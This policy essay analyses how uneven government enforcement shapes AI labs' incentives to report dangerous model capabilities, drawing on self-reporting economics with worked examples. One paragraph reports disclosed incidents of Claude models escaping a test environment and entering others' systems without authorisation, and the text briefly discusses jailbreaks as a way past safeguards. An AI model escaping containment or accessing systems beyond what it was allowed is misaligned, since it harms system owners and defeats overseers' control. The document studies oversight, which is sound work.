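# How selective enforcement changes AI labs' incentives to disclose dangerous capabilities

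## What labs can disclose, to whom, and what officials can do in return

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. The lab is usually the first to know of such a danger, and US federal law leaves it largely free to choose whom to tell. Officials have enforcement discretion, meaning that they decide whom to investigate, whom to punish and how hard. Selective enforcement is when they treat companies differently for reasons such as political relations, even though the companies' conduct is alike. A lab that expects harsher treatment may hesitate to report a danger, while a lab that expects to be favoured may report more freely than it otherwise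 would.

### Where a finding can go

Suppose a lab tests a new model on a simulated company network, and the model breaks in without human help. The lab can try to remove this ability, but it is hard to do so without making the model less useful to engineers who look for flaws in order to fix them. The lab may therefore prefer to keep the ability, build safeguards around it and limit who gets the model. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos, a model it announced in April 2026. Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, and Anthropic at first gave it only to a group of launch partners.

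The lab can also publish the result in the system card, the document released with a model that reports its abilities, test results and safeguards. Everyone then learns of the danger, including would-be attackers. The lab can report the result more quietly to a government testing body. In the United States this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and in Britain it is the AI Security Institute. The lab can warn its competitors, whose next models may well have the same skill, or it can say nothing.

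In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose which information labs should share and with whom. Only governments would see the details of training runs, which are commercially sensitive. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive evidence of dangerous capabilities, records of incidents and descriptions of safeguards. Labs would share with one another reciprocally, so a developer that contributed nothing would receive nothing, which would give labs a selfish reason to disclose even where no law requires it. They argue that a government recipient must be able to keep secrets, understand what it reads and act on it, and must also be independent, by which they mean motivated to carry out policy impartially. A lab that doubts the recipient's impartiality has a reason to withhold information even if it trusts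 the recipient to protect its trade secrets.

A lab that stays silent about a weakness may not keep it secret, though. Customers, rivals and outside testers can find the same weakness and report it, as Amazon did in a case that ended in export controls on Anthropic in June 2026.

### A danger is often not an offence

The simulated break-in shows that the model has a dangerous capability, but not whether an ordinary user could access it, because the lab will normally train the released model to refuse such requests and add filters. These safeguards can be weak. The best-known weakness is a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden help, while a narrow one unlocks only a little. How much a jailbreak matters depends on the capability it exposes, so a jailbreak for hacking matters little in a model that cannot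 hack.

Labs can disclose incidents that have already happened. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four disclosed cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other people's systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. Kolt and colleagues group near misses, or harms that almost happened, with incidents, and point out that the public databases of AI harms omit near misses.

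A violation is an act that a law forbids, and it need not accompany any of these. No federal statute makes it a crime to train a model that can hack. Even an incident is doubtful ground: the main federal computer-crime law is aimed at people who access a system intentionally or knowingly, and it is far from clear that a lab intends what a model does after slipping out of a test. (Some state laws and the European Union's AI Act do require certain reports, and there the silence itself can be the offence.)

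Self-reporting means telling an authority about one's own violation, incident or danger before it finds out. In most regulated industries, a company that self-reports confesses an offence and hopes for a smaller fine. But a lab that reports a dangerous capability has usually committed no offence, so there is no fine to reduce. Officials who want to respond must use some other power, and most of those powers were designed for other purposes.

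### What officials can give and take away

| Means | As a reward | As a punishment | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal contracts | Sales, access to classified networks | Cancellation, no renewal | Procurement statutes, with wide choice of supplier |
| Supply chain risk designation | None | Exclusion from government systems | Procurement statutes; needs a formal finding |
| Export controls | A licence, or a lifted restriction | Limits on foreign access to a model | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
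| Investigations | A closed file | Demands for documents, lawsuits | Federal Trade Commission Act and other statutes |
| Compulsory disclosure orders | None | Mandatory reports to the government | Defense Production Act of 1950, on a contested reading |
| Release negotiations | A quick nod | Delay, requests for changes | Informal pressure |
| Public praise or blame | Standing with customers and investors | The reverse | Informal pressure |

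The most obvious reward officials can offer is a contract. In May 2026 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Officials can also penalize a lab by designating it a supply chain risk, a formal finding by a US agency that a supplier's products endanger national security. The Pentagon has already applied this designation to Anthropic.

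President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make labs share safety test results, including whether users could trick a model past its guardrails. Republicans and the industry called that an overreach. President Trump scrapped the requirement and has not invoked the act since. Yet industry "still faces significant pressure to collaborate", according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. The article describes how OpenAI and Anthropic released their most powerful models in the summer of 2026 after threats of export controls, licensing requirements and talks with agencies that sometimes disagreed with one another.

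Accounts of that process differ. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "very productive". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, complained of "far too much confusion". All of them could be right, since how well a negotiation goes can vary from company to company when there are no written rules.

Officials' options are also less clear-cut in practice than the table's last column suggests. A threat to use a statutory power can be enough to change a company's behavior, in which case officials never use the power itself. A designation or subpoena leaves a document that a company can contest in court and a historian can read. A phone call about what might happen if a release goes ahead leaves much less of a record, which is one reason there is less evidence on informal pressure than on formal action.

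### The voluntary arrangements in December 2026

Three sets of federal promises now govern most of what labs tell Washington, and a company can walk away from any of them.

CAISI's testing agreements are the oldest, dating from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed with what was then the AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026. By then the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public has never seen. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) notes that labs often submit versions with reduced safeguards so that evaluators can measure the models' underlying abilities, and that the newer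 agreements provide for testing in classified environments. CAISI cannot block a release or compel a lab to hand anything over. The Next Web observes that a lab that found a dangerous capability could lawfully skip the evaluation and release the model.

CAISI looks weak on two of the qualities that Kolt and colleagues ask of a government body that receives disclosures. Its operating budget is $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan. Its independence came into question in 2026, when the White House pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration. Hiring an evaluator straight from any of the evaluated companies raises a fair concern about conflicts of interest, but the White House knew where Burns had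 worked when it chose him.

The second arrangement comes from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of June 2. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which systems are "covered frontier models" with the help of a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Biological dangers are not part of the definition. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. The order also creates a clearinghouse for software flaws, where a lab can report the flaws its model finds separately from the model's ability to find them.

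Under Section 3(c) of the order, none of this can be read as a mandatory licence. The order offers a candid lab modest protection. It provides for confidentiality and limits on use when access is given, but under Section 5(c) no one has a right to enforce the order against the government in court. The order also contains no safe harbour, meaning a rule that promises reduced or no punishment to those who report or test in a specified way.

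The order left the details to a framework, which the administration finished by early August and did not publish. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed it with selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right objected in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). They accepted that national security might justify withholding parts of the text, but argued that the government must at least disclose its standards and requirements. The framework was still secret as of October 13, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. Conner also asks whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments,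 which directly affects the British route for disclosing a finding.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the newest of the three. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI. Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord on September 29, 2026. Each company promised internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check that those controls work, an outside auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, but it creates no legal requirement. Microsoft, which lets CAISI test its models, did not sign. Meta and Nvidia signed but were not among the five labs in the CAISI programme as of May.

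The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the published terms mention them reporting to the board but not to the government or the public.

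Officials still want labs to report problems. The task force that negotiated these dates, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies in October that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting that week. One of its vice chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for labs to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is another of its leaders. So the people who will receive the warnings include a senior official of the department that buys AI and designates suppliers, and the head of an agency that investigates companies. There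 is a good argument for this, since a warning is of little use to someone who cannot act on it, but it also means that labs report their weaknesses to people who can use that information against them.

### Telling selective enforcement from its neighbours

Officials can treat labs differently without enforcing the law selectively. Two labs might have the same universal jailbreak. One reports it within a day, sends engineers to help the government and closes the gap, while the other hides it for three months. If officials go easier on the first lab, they are rewarding real cooperation, and any other lab could earn the same treatment by behaving the same way. Officials also have too few staff to pursue everything, so they set priorities. The June order, for example, directs the Attorney General to prioritize computer-crime cases involving AI. That priority is public, is based on the kind of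 conduct, and applies to "anyone".

Enforcement is selective when officials treat labs differently for similar conduct. One test is to ask whether a lab on better terms with the administration would have received the same response if it had reported the same thing at the same time.

The test is hard to apply. Axios reports that when the government's concerns about Anthropic came to a head, officials and industry had no shared view of how severe a jailbreak must be to raise alarm. Without one, nobody could say with confidence that two jailbreaks were alike. Because the benchmark for hacking ability is classified and the review framework is unpublished, outsiders may suspect favouritism where officials saw a real difference in danger, or miss favouritism when it does occur.

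When a lab decides what to disclose, officials' true motives may matter less than what the lab has seen happen to others. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when companies keep silent because they have seen someone else punished for speaking. Even an entirely justified punishment can have this effect if the justification stays secret.

Officials can retaliate against a lab, meaning punish it for what it has said or refused, in two situations. The lab may have disclosed a danger, which gives the government information, or refused a customer on safety grounds, which withholds a product. Anthropic did the latter when it would not let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The two kinds of retaliation need separate evidence, because proof that officials punished a refusal would not show that they punish disclosure. Still, a company already in disfavour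 may reasonably fear that officials will read its next safety report with hostility.

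## When reporting pays: the economics of self-reporting under unequal enforcement

How much that fear matters depends on what the lab expects to happen if it says nothing. Economists use a short calculation to compare the losses from reporting with the losses from silence, which they developed with polluters and hit-and-run drivers in mind.

### The reporting condition

The standard account comes from Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Imagine a company that has broken a rule. If it says nothing, officials find out with probability p and make it pay f. Otherwise it pays nothing, so silence costs p × f on average. If it reports, it pays r for certain and officials look no further. A company that cares only about its average cost reports when

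r ≤ p × f

This is the reporting condition. It also holds when the harm is partly a matter of luck. Kaplow and Shavell give the case of a firm that takes precautions against spilling a pollutant and, if a spill happens anyway, reports it. An AI lab is usually in that position, since it does not set out to build a model that yields to jailbreaks. (The arithmetic starts once the lab knows of the danger. A lab that never tested has nothing to report.)

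Suppose the chance of detection (p) is 0.3, the penalty if caught (f) is $100 million and the cost of reporting (r) is $20 million. Silence costs the company $30 million on average, so it reports and saves an average of $10 million. It would stop reporting if r rose above $30 million or p fell below 0.2. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) make the same point in *Public Enforcement of Law* with a fine of $1,000 and a 10% chance of detection. Silence then costs $100 on average, so a fine of $95 or even $99 for violators who report themselves is low enough to induce them to report.

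Officials also gain from this. Suppose they oversee 1,000 companies, 100 of which have broken the rule, and they examine 30% at random. Without self-reporting, they examine 300 companies. If they set the penalty for self-reporting at r = 30, equal to the average penalty for staying silent, all 100 guilty companies report. The average penalty for breaking the rule is unchanged, so no more companies break it, but officials now need to examine only 30% of the other 900, which is 270 companies instead of 300.

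By that standard, r = 20 is too generous. Officials could examine a fifth of the companies instead of three tenths and still get every report. The low r also makes violations more tempting, because a company that stands to gain 25 from breaking the rule will do so if it can report and pay 20, but not if it must pay 30. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the best r equals p × f. Real officials will not set r at exactly that figure, though, and much of what follows depends on the size of the gap.

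Malik, an economist working on pollution, independently reached a similar result in 1993. Rablen and Samuel (2021), in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, credit both papers with showing that self-reporting can achieve a given level of compliance more cheaply. Malik's model includes inaccurate monitoring and punishments that cost money to impose. Under self-reporting, officials in his model audit less often but punish more often, because every firm that reports itself has to pay something, so the saving is not guaranteed. Kaplow and Shavell find a similar limit when they add a cost for processing each payment. With p = 0.3, self-reporting saves money only if an examination costs more than about 2.3 times as much as the processing. That condition may be hard to meet for AI, because processing a report of a dangerous capability means understanding it and probably rerunning the tests.

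Self-reporting also reduces risk, and most companies would rather lose a known sum than gamble on losing a much larger one. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) shows that such a company will report if the penalty for reporting, r, is no more than the certain loss it would consider as bad as the gamble. For example, a lab that would pay 35 to avoid a 30% chance of losing 100 will report at any penalty up to 35. At a penalty of 35, the government collects 5 more than the lab's expected loss of 30 from not reporting, which is the premium the lab pays for certainty.

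Self-reporting can also reduce the use of punishments that hurt bystanders. A fine only moves money from one party to another, while each prison sentence harms society. Kaplow and Shavell show that self-reporting lets a government keep the threat of prison but use prison less often. Barring a lab from a market resembles prison in this respect, since the lab's customers lose the product too.

### What an early report is worth

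Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that early word of a toxic spill can make it easier to limit the damage. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) builds a model around this benefit. In the model, firms that report their pollution always clean it up, while firms that stay silent clean up only if officials catch them. If the probability of being caught, p, is 0.3, reporting raises the share of spills cleaned up from 30% to 100%.

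The cost of repairs, however, weakens the incentive to report. Say a repair costs 10, and a silent company pays for it only if officials catch it. Reporting then costs 20 + 10 = 30 and silence costs an average of 0.3 × (100 + 10) = 33, so the company still reports. If the repair costs 20, reporting costs 40 and silence costs 36, so the company stays silent. Companies therefore have the most reason to hide the problems that are most expensive to fix, and officials who want those problems reported must charge companies less for reporting them.

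AI labs differ from polluters here. A lab can fix a weak safeguard without telling anyone, and often has commercial reasons to do so, but it has to share what it knows to help others, such as a rival whose model is vulnerable to the same jailbreak or the maker of an operating system in which the lab's model has found a flaw. More of the benefit of an early report therefore goes to outsiders, and the lab has no selfish reason to count that benefit when comparing r with p × f. *Regulation with Direct Benefits of Information Disclosure and Imperfect Monitoring* models programmes that make firms disclose harmful emissions, and it includes direct benefits of this sort. A government that cares about these benefits should be willing to set r below the level it would choose only to save on inspections.

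### What the company has to know

The scheme works only if the company knows p, f and r, and trusts officials to impose no more than r. Kaplow and Shavell assume this. In their basic model, everyone who commits the same act faces the same terms, and officials aim only to maximise social welfare. Polinsky and Shavell call the assumption about officials conventional. They also observed in 1998 that economists had given relatively little attention to how enforcers behave when they pursue their own interests.

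American labs have few of these assurances. Since a dangerous capability is usually not an offence, r and f may both be zero on paper. A lab then faces the same penalty whether it reports or stays silent, so any loss from reporting, however small, is enough to keep it silent. In practice f is not zero, because a lab that hid a danger can lose contracts, customers, lawsuits and foreign sales when the danger comes to light. It makes sense to let f stand for that whole loss, and r for every loss officials ordinarily impose on a lab for reporting, whether or not a statute calls it a penalty.

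The chance of detection also varies between labs for non-political reasons. A lab that lets anyone download its model has thousands of unpaid testers, while one that runs a model only in-house has hardly any. Kaplow and Shavell give this as one reason some people stay silent: they know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. At p = 0.1 the expected penalty for silence is only 10, so an offer of r = 20 would not persuade a lab facing those odds to report. Officials could cut r to 10, but they would then be giving the same bargain to companies they were likely to catch anyway. *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension* (Innes, 2000) finds that the best scheme does not get everyone to report, and that officials can often do better by drawing in only those who run a high enough risk of being caught.

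Officials may also examine a lab and miss the danger. Suppose they examine the lab with probability 0.3 but miss the danger in one of every three examinations. The expected cost of silence is now 20, the same as the cost of reporting, so the lab has no reason to prefer either. This matters for AI because developers understand their systems better than the officials who examine them.

### Favour and disfavour

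In the next case, officials treat labs differently for the same conduct, but the ordinary terms are still p = 0.3, f = 100 and r = 20.

| How officials treat the lab | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary terms | 20 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | Report |
| They forgive 80%, but only if they catch it | 20 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | Stay silent |
| They forgive 80% either way | 4 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | Report |
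| They add a political penalty of 25 to any report | 20 + 25 = 45 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | Stay silent |
| They add the penalty and also watch closely, so p = 0.6 | 20 + 25 = 45 | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | Report |

Leniency that applies equally to reporting and concealing doesn't change which is better for the lab. If r and f are both multiplied by 0.2, the condition becomes 0.2r ≤ p × 0.2f, which simplifies to the original. A well-connected lab therefore need not be secretive. But its saving from reporting shrinks from 10 to 2, so considerations too small to sway an ordinary lab can now decide whether it reports.

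One of these is the lab's relationship with officials. Officials who have praised a lab or bought its products may be unhappy to learn that its newest model helps people make weapons. Suppose the lab would lose goodwill worth V whether it reported or was caught staying silent. Reporting costs 4 + V and silence costs 0.3 × (20 + V), so the lab reports only if V is below about 2.9. An ordinary lab would report until V passed 14. Favour reduces the lab's penalties but not the value of its goodwill, so a favoured lab may keep quiet about something that an ordinary competitor would report.

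Leniency only for those who are caught has a much larger effect, because r would have to fall from 20 to 6 before reporting was worthwhile. Officials could create this situation unintentionally if they went easy on a friendly lab when its problems surfaced but never offered terms for coming forward. *Self Reporting Reduces Corruption in Law Enforcement* (Burlando and Motta, 2007) analyzes a formally similar case, in which inspectors take bribes. An offender who meets such an inspector pays a bribe worth a fraction of the fine, so a self-reporting discount based on the full fine no longer attracts confessions. The arithmetic is the same if the inspector is lenient out of friendship instead of for a bribe. The paper also points out that an offender who reports and pays the government directly never has to meet the inspector, which removes the opportunity for a bribe. A published penalty for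 AI labs that report themselves would similarly leave less for a friendly official to decide.

A disfavoured lab that reports faces r plus a political penalty, s, such as a lost contract, a hostile investigation or a delayed release. If being caught would bring only the ordinary penalty, the lab can bear an s of up to 10 and still report. At 25 it stays silent, even if officials would add the same political penalty on catching it. The expected penalty is then 0.3 × 125 = 37.5 for silence, against 45 for reporting, because a silent lab has a 70% chance of escaping both penalties.

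None of this depends on officials' motives. An export restriction costs the lab as much when they impose it because a danger is grave as when they impose it out of spite. Even a scrupulous government cannot sensibly promise to do nothing when it hears of a serious danger, so it cannot promise that reporting one will cost the lab little. The most it can do is take the same protective steps however it learned of the danger, so that the lab isn't penalized for reporting, and add a penalty for concealment.

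Disfavour can also encourage a lab to report, because officials who distrust a lab are likely to watch it, and rivals may be readier to bring them complaints about it. With s = 25, the lab starts to report once p reaches 0.45. At 0.6, the expected loss from silence exceeds that from reporting by 15, so the lab reports even to officials it may regard as enemies because it expects them to find out anyway.

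The lab might prefer to hide better. If spending 5 on secrecy brings p back down from 0.6 to 0.3, silence costs a total of 35, which is again less than the 45 it costs to report. Rablen and Samuel credit Innes with showing, in a later paper, that firms waste less on avoiding detection when they can report themselves. A political penalty undoes some of that benefit because reporting is no longer a cheap alternative to hiding.

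### Uncertain prices and changing governments

The example so far assumes that the lab knows what a report would cost, but if officials have wide discretion, it has to guess. Suppose it expects to pay the usual 20 but sees a one-in-five chance that officials will make it pay 80. The average cost of a report is then 32, which is more than the 30 it expects silence to cost, so the lab stays silent. Uncertainty can discourage reporting even when the average stays the same. If r is equally likely to be 0 or 40, it still averages 20, but reporting no longer gives the lab a certain cost, which a cautious company would pay extra to have.

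Labs may not judge the average penalty well. Polinsky and Shavell note that people act on the penalties they perceive, and that they know less about penalties that officials set case by case. In their example, sentences for robbery run from a month to ten years, and would-be robbers may have only a rough idea of the range and no idea of the average. If labs think this way, one severe response to a report could influence them more than a dozen reports that led to nothing.

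A lab can also delay its decision about whether to report. *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting* (Feess and Walzl, 2006) models offenders who learn more about their own chance of detection after the act, which makes the option of reporting later valuable. Suppose a lab's chance of detection will turn out to be either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal odds. If it must decide today, it uses the average of 0.3 and reports, at a cost of 20. If it can wait, it will stay silent if the chance is 0.1, at an expected cost of 10, and report if the chance is 0.5, at a cost of 20. The lab waits because this lowers its average cost to 15.

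Officials can remove the advantage of waiting by charging more for late reports. If a late report costs 40, waiting costs 25 on average, so the lab reports at once. Kaplow and Shavell recommend something similar for criminal suspects, with a large reduction in punishment for confessing when the police have little evidence and a small one after they have built their case. This is difficult to apply to AI because officials need to know when the lab first learned of the danger, and the lab controls most of the records that would show it.

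Governments change, and favour may end with them. Return to the lab that officials forgive 80% if they catch it. A danger that it hides today may come to light under a new administration that owes it nothing and charges the full 100. If half of the 0.3 chance of discovery falls after the change, silence costs 0.15 × 20 + 0.15 × 100 = 18, still slightly less than a report at 20. Once the later period holds more than about 58% of the chance, the lab does better to report now. A lab that expects its friends to leave office soon, or its successors' models to expose the flaw in a few years, thus has a reason for candour that a lab in secure favour does not. (A new administration could also reopen the case of a lab that did report, which weakens that reason.)

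The prospect of new officials gives a disfavoured lab a reason to delay reporting. Reporting today costs it 45, and never reporting costs it 30 on average. Suppose it expects the political penalty to vanish at the next change of government, and puts the chance of discovery before then at 0.1. Waiting until then has an expected cost of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28, the lowest of the three. The government will probably learn of the danger eventually, but anyone who needed the warning will go without it in the meantime.

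### Customers and rivals

Customers, as well as officials, react to a report. Banks and hospitals may trust a supplier more for admitting a weakness promptly. If that trust is worth t to the lab, reporting costs r + s − t, and the disfavoured lab in the table would report for any t of at least 15. If the report instead frightens customers, t is negative. The value of t also depends on where the lab reports. A public system card may win a good deal of trust or frighten many customers, while a confidential warning to a government testing body does little of either.

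Fear of losing sales depends on what competitors do. Most models of self-reporting leave this out because they assume so many firms that none affects the others. Rablen and Samuel model an industry with few firms, which is closer to frontier AI. Each firm still follows the reporting condition, but how self-reporting affects the care firms take depends on how much competition there is. If inspecting a large firm costs no more than inspecting a small one, self-reporting raises compliance in competitive markets and lowers it in concentrated ones. If the cost grows with the firm's size, the pattern reverses. Self-reporting benefits society in all these cases, because the savings on inspection outweigh any loss of compliance.

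However, their firms lose no customers by reporting. Suppose two labs on ordinary terms discover the same weakness. A lab that reports alone loses sales worth 15, of which 5 go to its silent rival and the rest to other suppliers or to nobody. If the rival reports, reporting costs the lab 20 and silence costs 30 − 5 = 25, so it reports. If the rival stays silent, reporting costs 35 and silence costs 30, so it stays silent. Both labs reporting and both staying silent are therefore stable outcomes. If the silent rival won more than 10 of the 15, silence would always be cheaper and neither lab would report. Both labs are better off when both report, but neither wants to go first without some assurance that the other will report too.

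Selective leniency can destroy that assurance. Suppose officials would forgive one of the two labs 80% of its penalty if they caught it. That lab stays silent whatever its rival does, because it loses at most 6 by doing so. The other lab expects this and stays silent too, even though officials have not threatened it or changed its terms. The government therefore receives neither lab's report.

However, when a lab reports a weakness that its rivals probably share, officials know what to look for, and p rises for everyone else. If p rises to 0.6, an ordinary rival that stays silent faces an average penalty of 60, far more than the sales it could win, and will quickly report too. The first lab then loses few sales, and expecting this may persuade it to report. The favoured rival is harder to persuade, because at p = 0.6 silence still costs it at most 12, while reporting costs it 20.

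Counting everything, with L for the sales that a lab gives up by reporting, it reports when

r + s + L − t ≤ p × f

Officials who play favourites can change most of these terms at once. Favouring a lab may reduce r and f together, which changes little, or f alone, which encourages silence. Hostility to a lab raises both the political penalty, s, and the chance of detection, p. When f is 100, a rise of ten percentage points in p offsets a rise of 10 in s, so whether the lab becomes more or less candid depends on which increase is larger at that rate. Theory alone can't determine the direction of the effect, which depends on how actual labs and officials behave and has to be settled with evidence about them.

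## Whether to look: how penalties for known dangers affect testing

A lab can avoid deciding whether to report a dangerous capability by not testing for it. If penalties fall only on labs with something to report, labs have more reason not to test.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab is deciding whether to test a new model for a danger that exists with probability 0.2. The test costs 2. If the lab finds the danger, it pays 20 for reporting it and 10 for repairing it, so the average cost of testing is

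2 + 0.2 × (20 + 10) = 8

If the lab does not test and the danger exists, someone discovers the harm with probability 0.3 and officials impose a penalty of 100. The average cost of not testing is

0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6

so the lab does not look. (Adding a repair bill to the penalty raises this to 6.6, which changes nothing.) If officials cut the cost of reporting to 5, testing costs 2 + 0.2 × 15 = 5, and the lab tests.

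Labs are better off not testing once the charge for reporting a danger exceeds 10. But a lab that already knows of a danger will pay up to 20 to report it, because hiding it has an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 = 30 and repairing it costs 10. A charge between 10 and 20 therefore discourages labs from testing, even though every lab that knows of a danger still reports it. Officials who judged the policy by how honestly labs report what they know would not notice the drop in testing.

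A lab that doesn't know about a danger may also face a smaller penalty, since courts and officials tend to punish a company more harshly for a danger it knew about. If the penalty for an ignorant lab is 60 instead of 100, the expected cost of not testing falls to 3.6, and the lab again does not test, even when reporting costs only 5. It would not test even if reporting were free, because the test and the expected cost of repair still come to 4. If reporting costs 20 again, labs that think a danger is more likely save more by not testing: a lab that sees a 20% chance of danger saves 4.4, and one that sees a 50% chance saves 8.

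Selective enforcement further discourages testing by both favoured and disfavoured labs. For a favoured lab that expects officials to forgive 80% of the penalty if they catch it, not testing has an expected cost of only 0.2 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.2, which is less than the test's price of 2. Suppose a disfavoured lab faces a political penalty of 25 for any report and a 0.6 chance of detection. It would report any danger it knew about, because reporting and repairing cost 55 and hiding costs 60. But testing has an expected cost of 2 + 0.2 × 55 = 13, compared with 12 for not testing, so the lab doesn't test.

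The example leaves out the option of fixing the flaw and telling nobody. If no one would find out, testing costs 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4, and a lab on ordinary terms would test. Penalties on reporting should therefore discourage testing most when a lab cannot fix the flaw secretly. For example, the lab may be unable to remove a model's hacking skill without also removing its programming skill, or thousands of people may have already downloaded the flawed model.

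### Does a duty to disclose reduce testing?

Economists first studied this problem with ordinary products. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, working paper 1984, journal article 1985) considers a seller who can test a product's quality for free. If the seller may keep the result private, a buyer who sees no result cannot tell whether the seller skipped the test or hid a bad result. Because testing is free, the buyer suspects the worst, and the seller does better to test and publish. If the law makes sellers disclose whatever they know, the buyer takes silence to mean that the seller did not test. A seller who would rather not know the quality can then skip the test without appearing to hide a bad result.

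Less testing is not always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that sellers who may keep quiet have too much incentive to investigate, since they can charge more after good news and withhold bad news. He concludes that the law should make sellers disclose. He also distinguishes information that only reveals a thing's value sooner from information that lets someone increase that value. Tests for dangerous capabilities provide the second kind, because people can use the results to repair the model or prepare for the danger, so losing these tests matters more. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* adds that mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal when the owner knows more than the buyer even before investigating. Labs are usually in that position, because their engineers have watched the model throughout training.

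The fullest comparison is in Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). In their model, testing costs some firms more than others, and some firms do not test. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one that has not tested. Mandatory disclosure removes that option, which makes testing less valuable to firms, so fewer of them test. If demand is linear, a test under mandatory disclosure is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society.

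Either rule can turn out better in this model. But letting firms keep quiet helps only because more of them test, and some then learn that their product is safer than average and tell their customers. That is a weak argument for secrecy about dangerous capabilities, where outsiders most need the bad news. The customers in the model also bear the harm themselves and buy less when they fear it, whereas an AI system that helps criminals break into a hospital mostly harms people who never bought it. The narrower finding that the freedom to stay silent encourages testing applies best to AI.

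### When a test creates evidence

In practice, testing can make officials more likely to discover a danger, because it leaves reports, emails and employees who know the result. The analysis so far has left this out. When the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its brewery in Golden, Colorado, it found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the violations, which state officials would never have known about otherwise, and the state used that disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses the case to introduce a model in which investigating raises a firm's chance of being caught.

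Suppose a harm of 100 comes to light with probability 0.3 if the firm has investigated and 0.15 if it has not. To make the investigating firm's expected fine equal the harm, officials must set the fine at about 333. A firm that has not investigated then expects to pay only 50, so it gains too little from finding and fixing the problem. If the problem is too expensive to fix, investigating only raises the firm's expected fine from 50 to 100.

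Pfaff and Sanchirico propose fining ignorant firms more, 667 in this case, so that firms that investigate and firms that don't both expect to pay 100. Officials seldom know whether a firm investigated, but they know how they caught it. Suppose incriminating documents turn up in 70% of cases against firms that investigated and 20% of cases against firms that did not. Both expected fines equal the harm if officials charge four thirds of the harm when they find documents and eight times the harm when they do not. (The paper gives the lower fine as one third of the harm, but the expected fines do not equal the harm at that figure.) Officials and juries normally do the opposite and treat a damning internal report as a reason for a heavier punishment.

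Some evidence suggests that firms respond to legal protection for their own audits. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across US states from 1989 to 2003. Laws that kept audit findings out of court, or gave limited immunity for reported violations, tended to reduce toxic pollution by encouraging firms to audit themselves. Sweeping immunity increased pollution because firms had less reason to prevent it.

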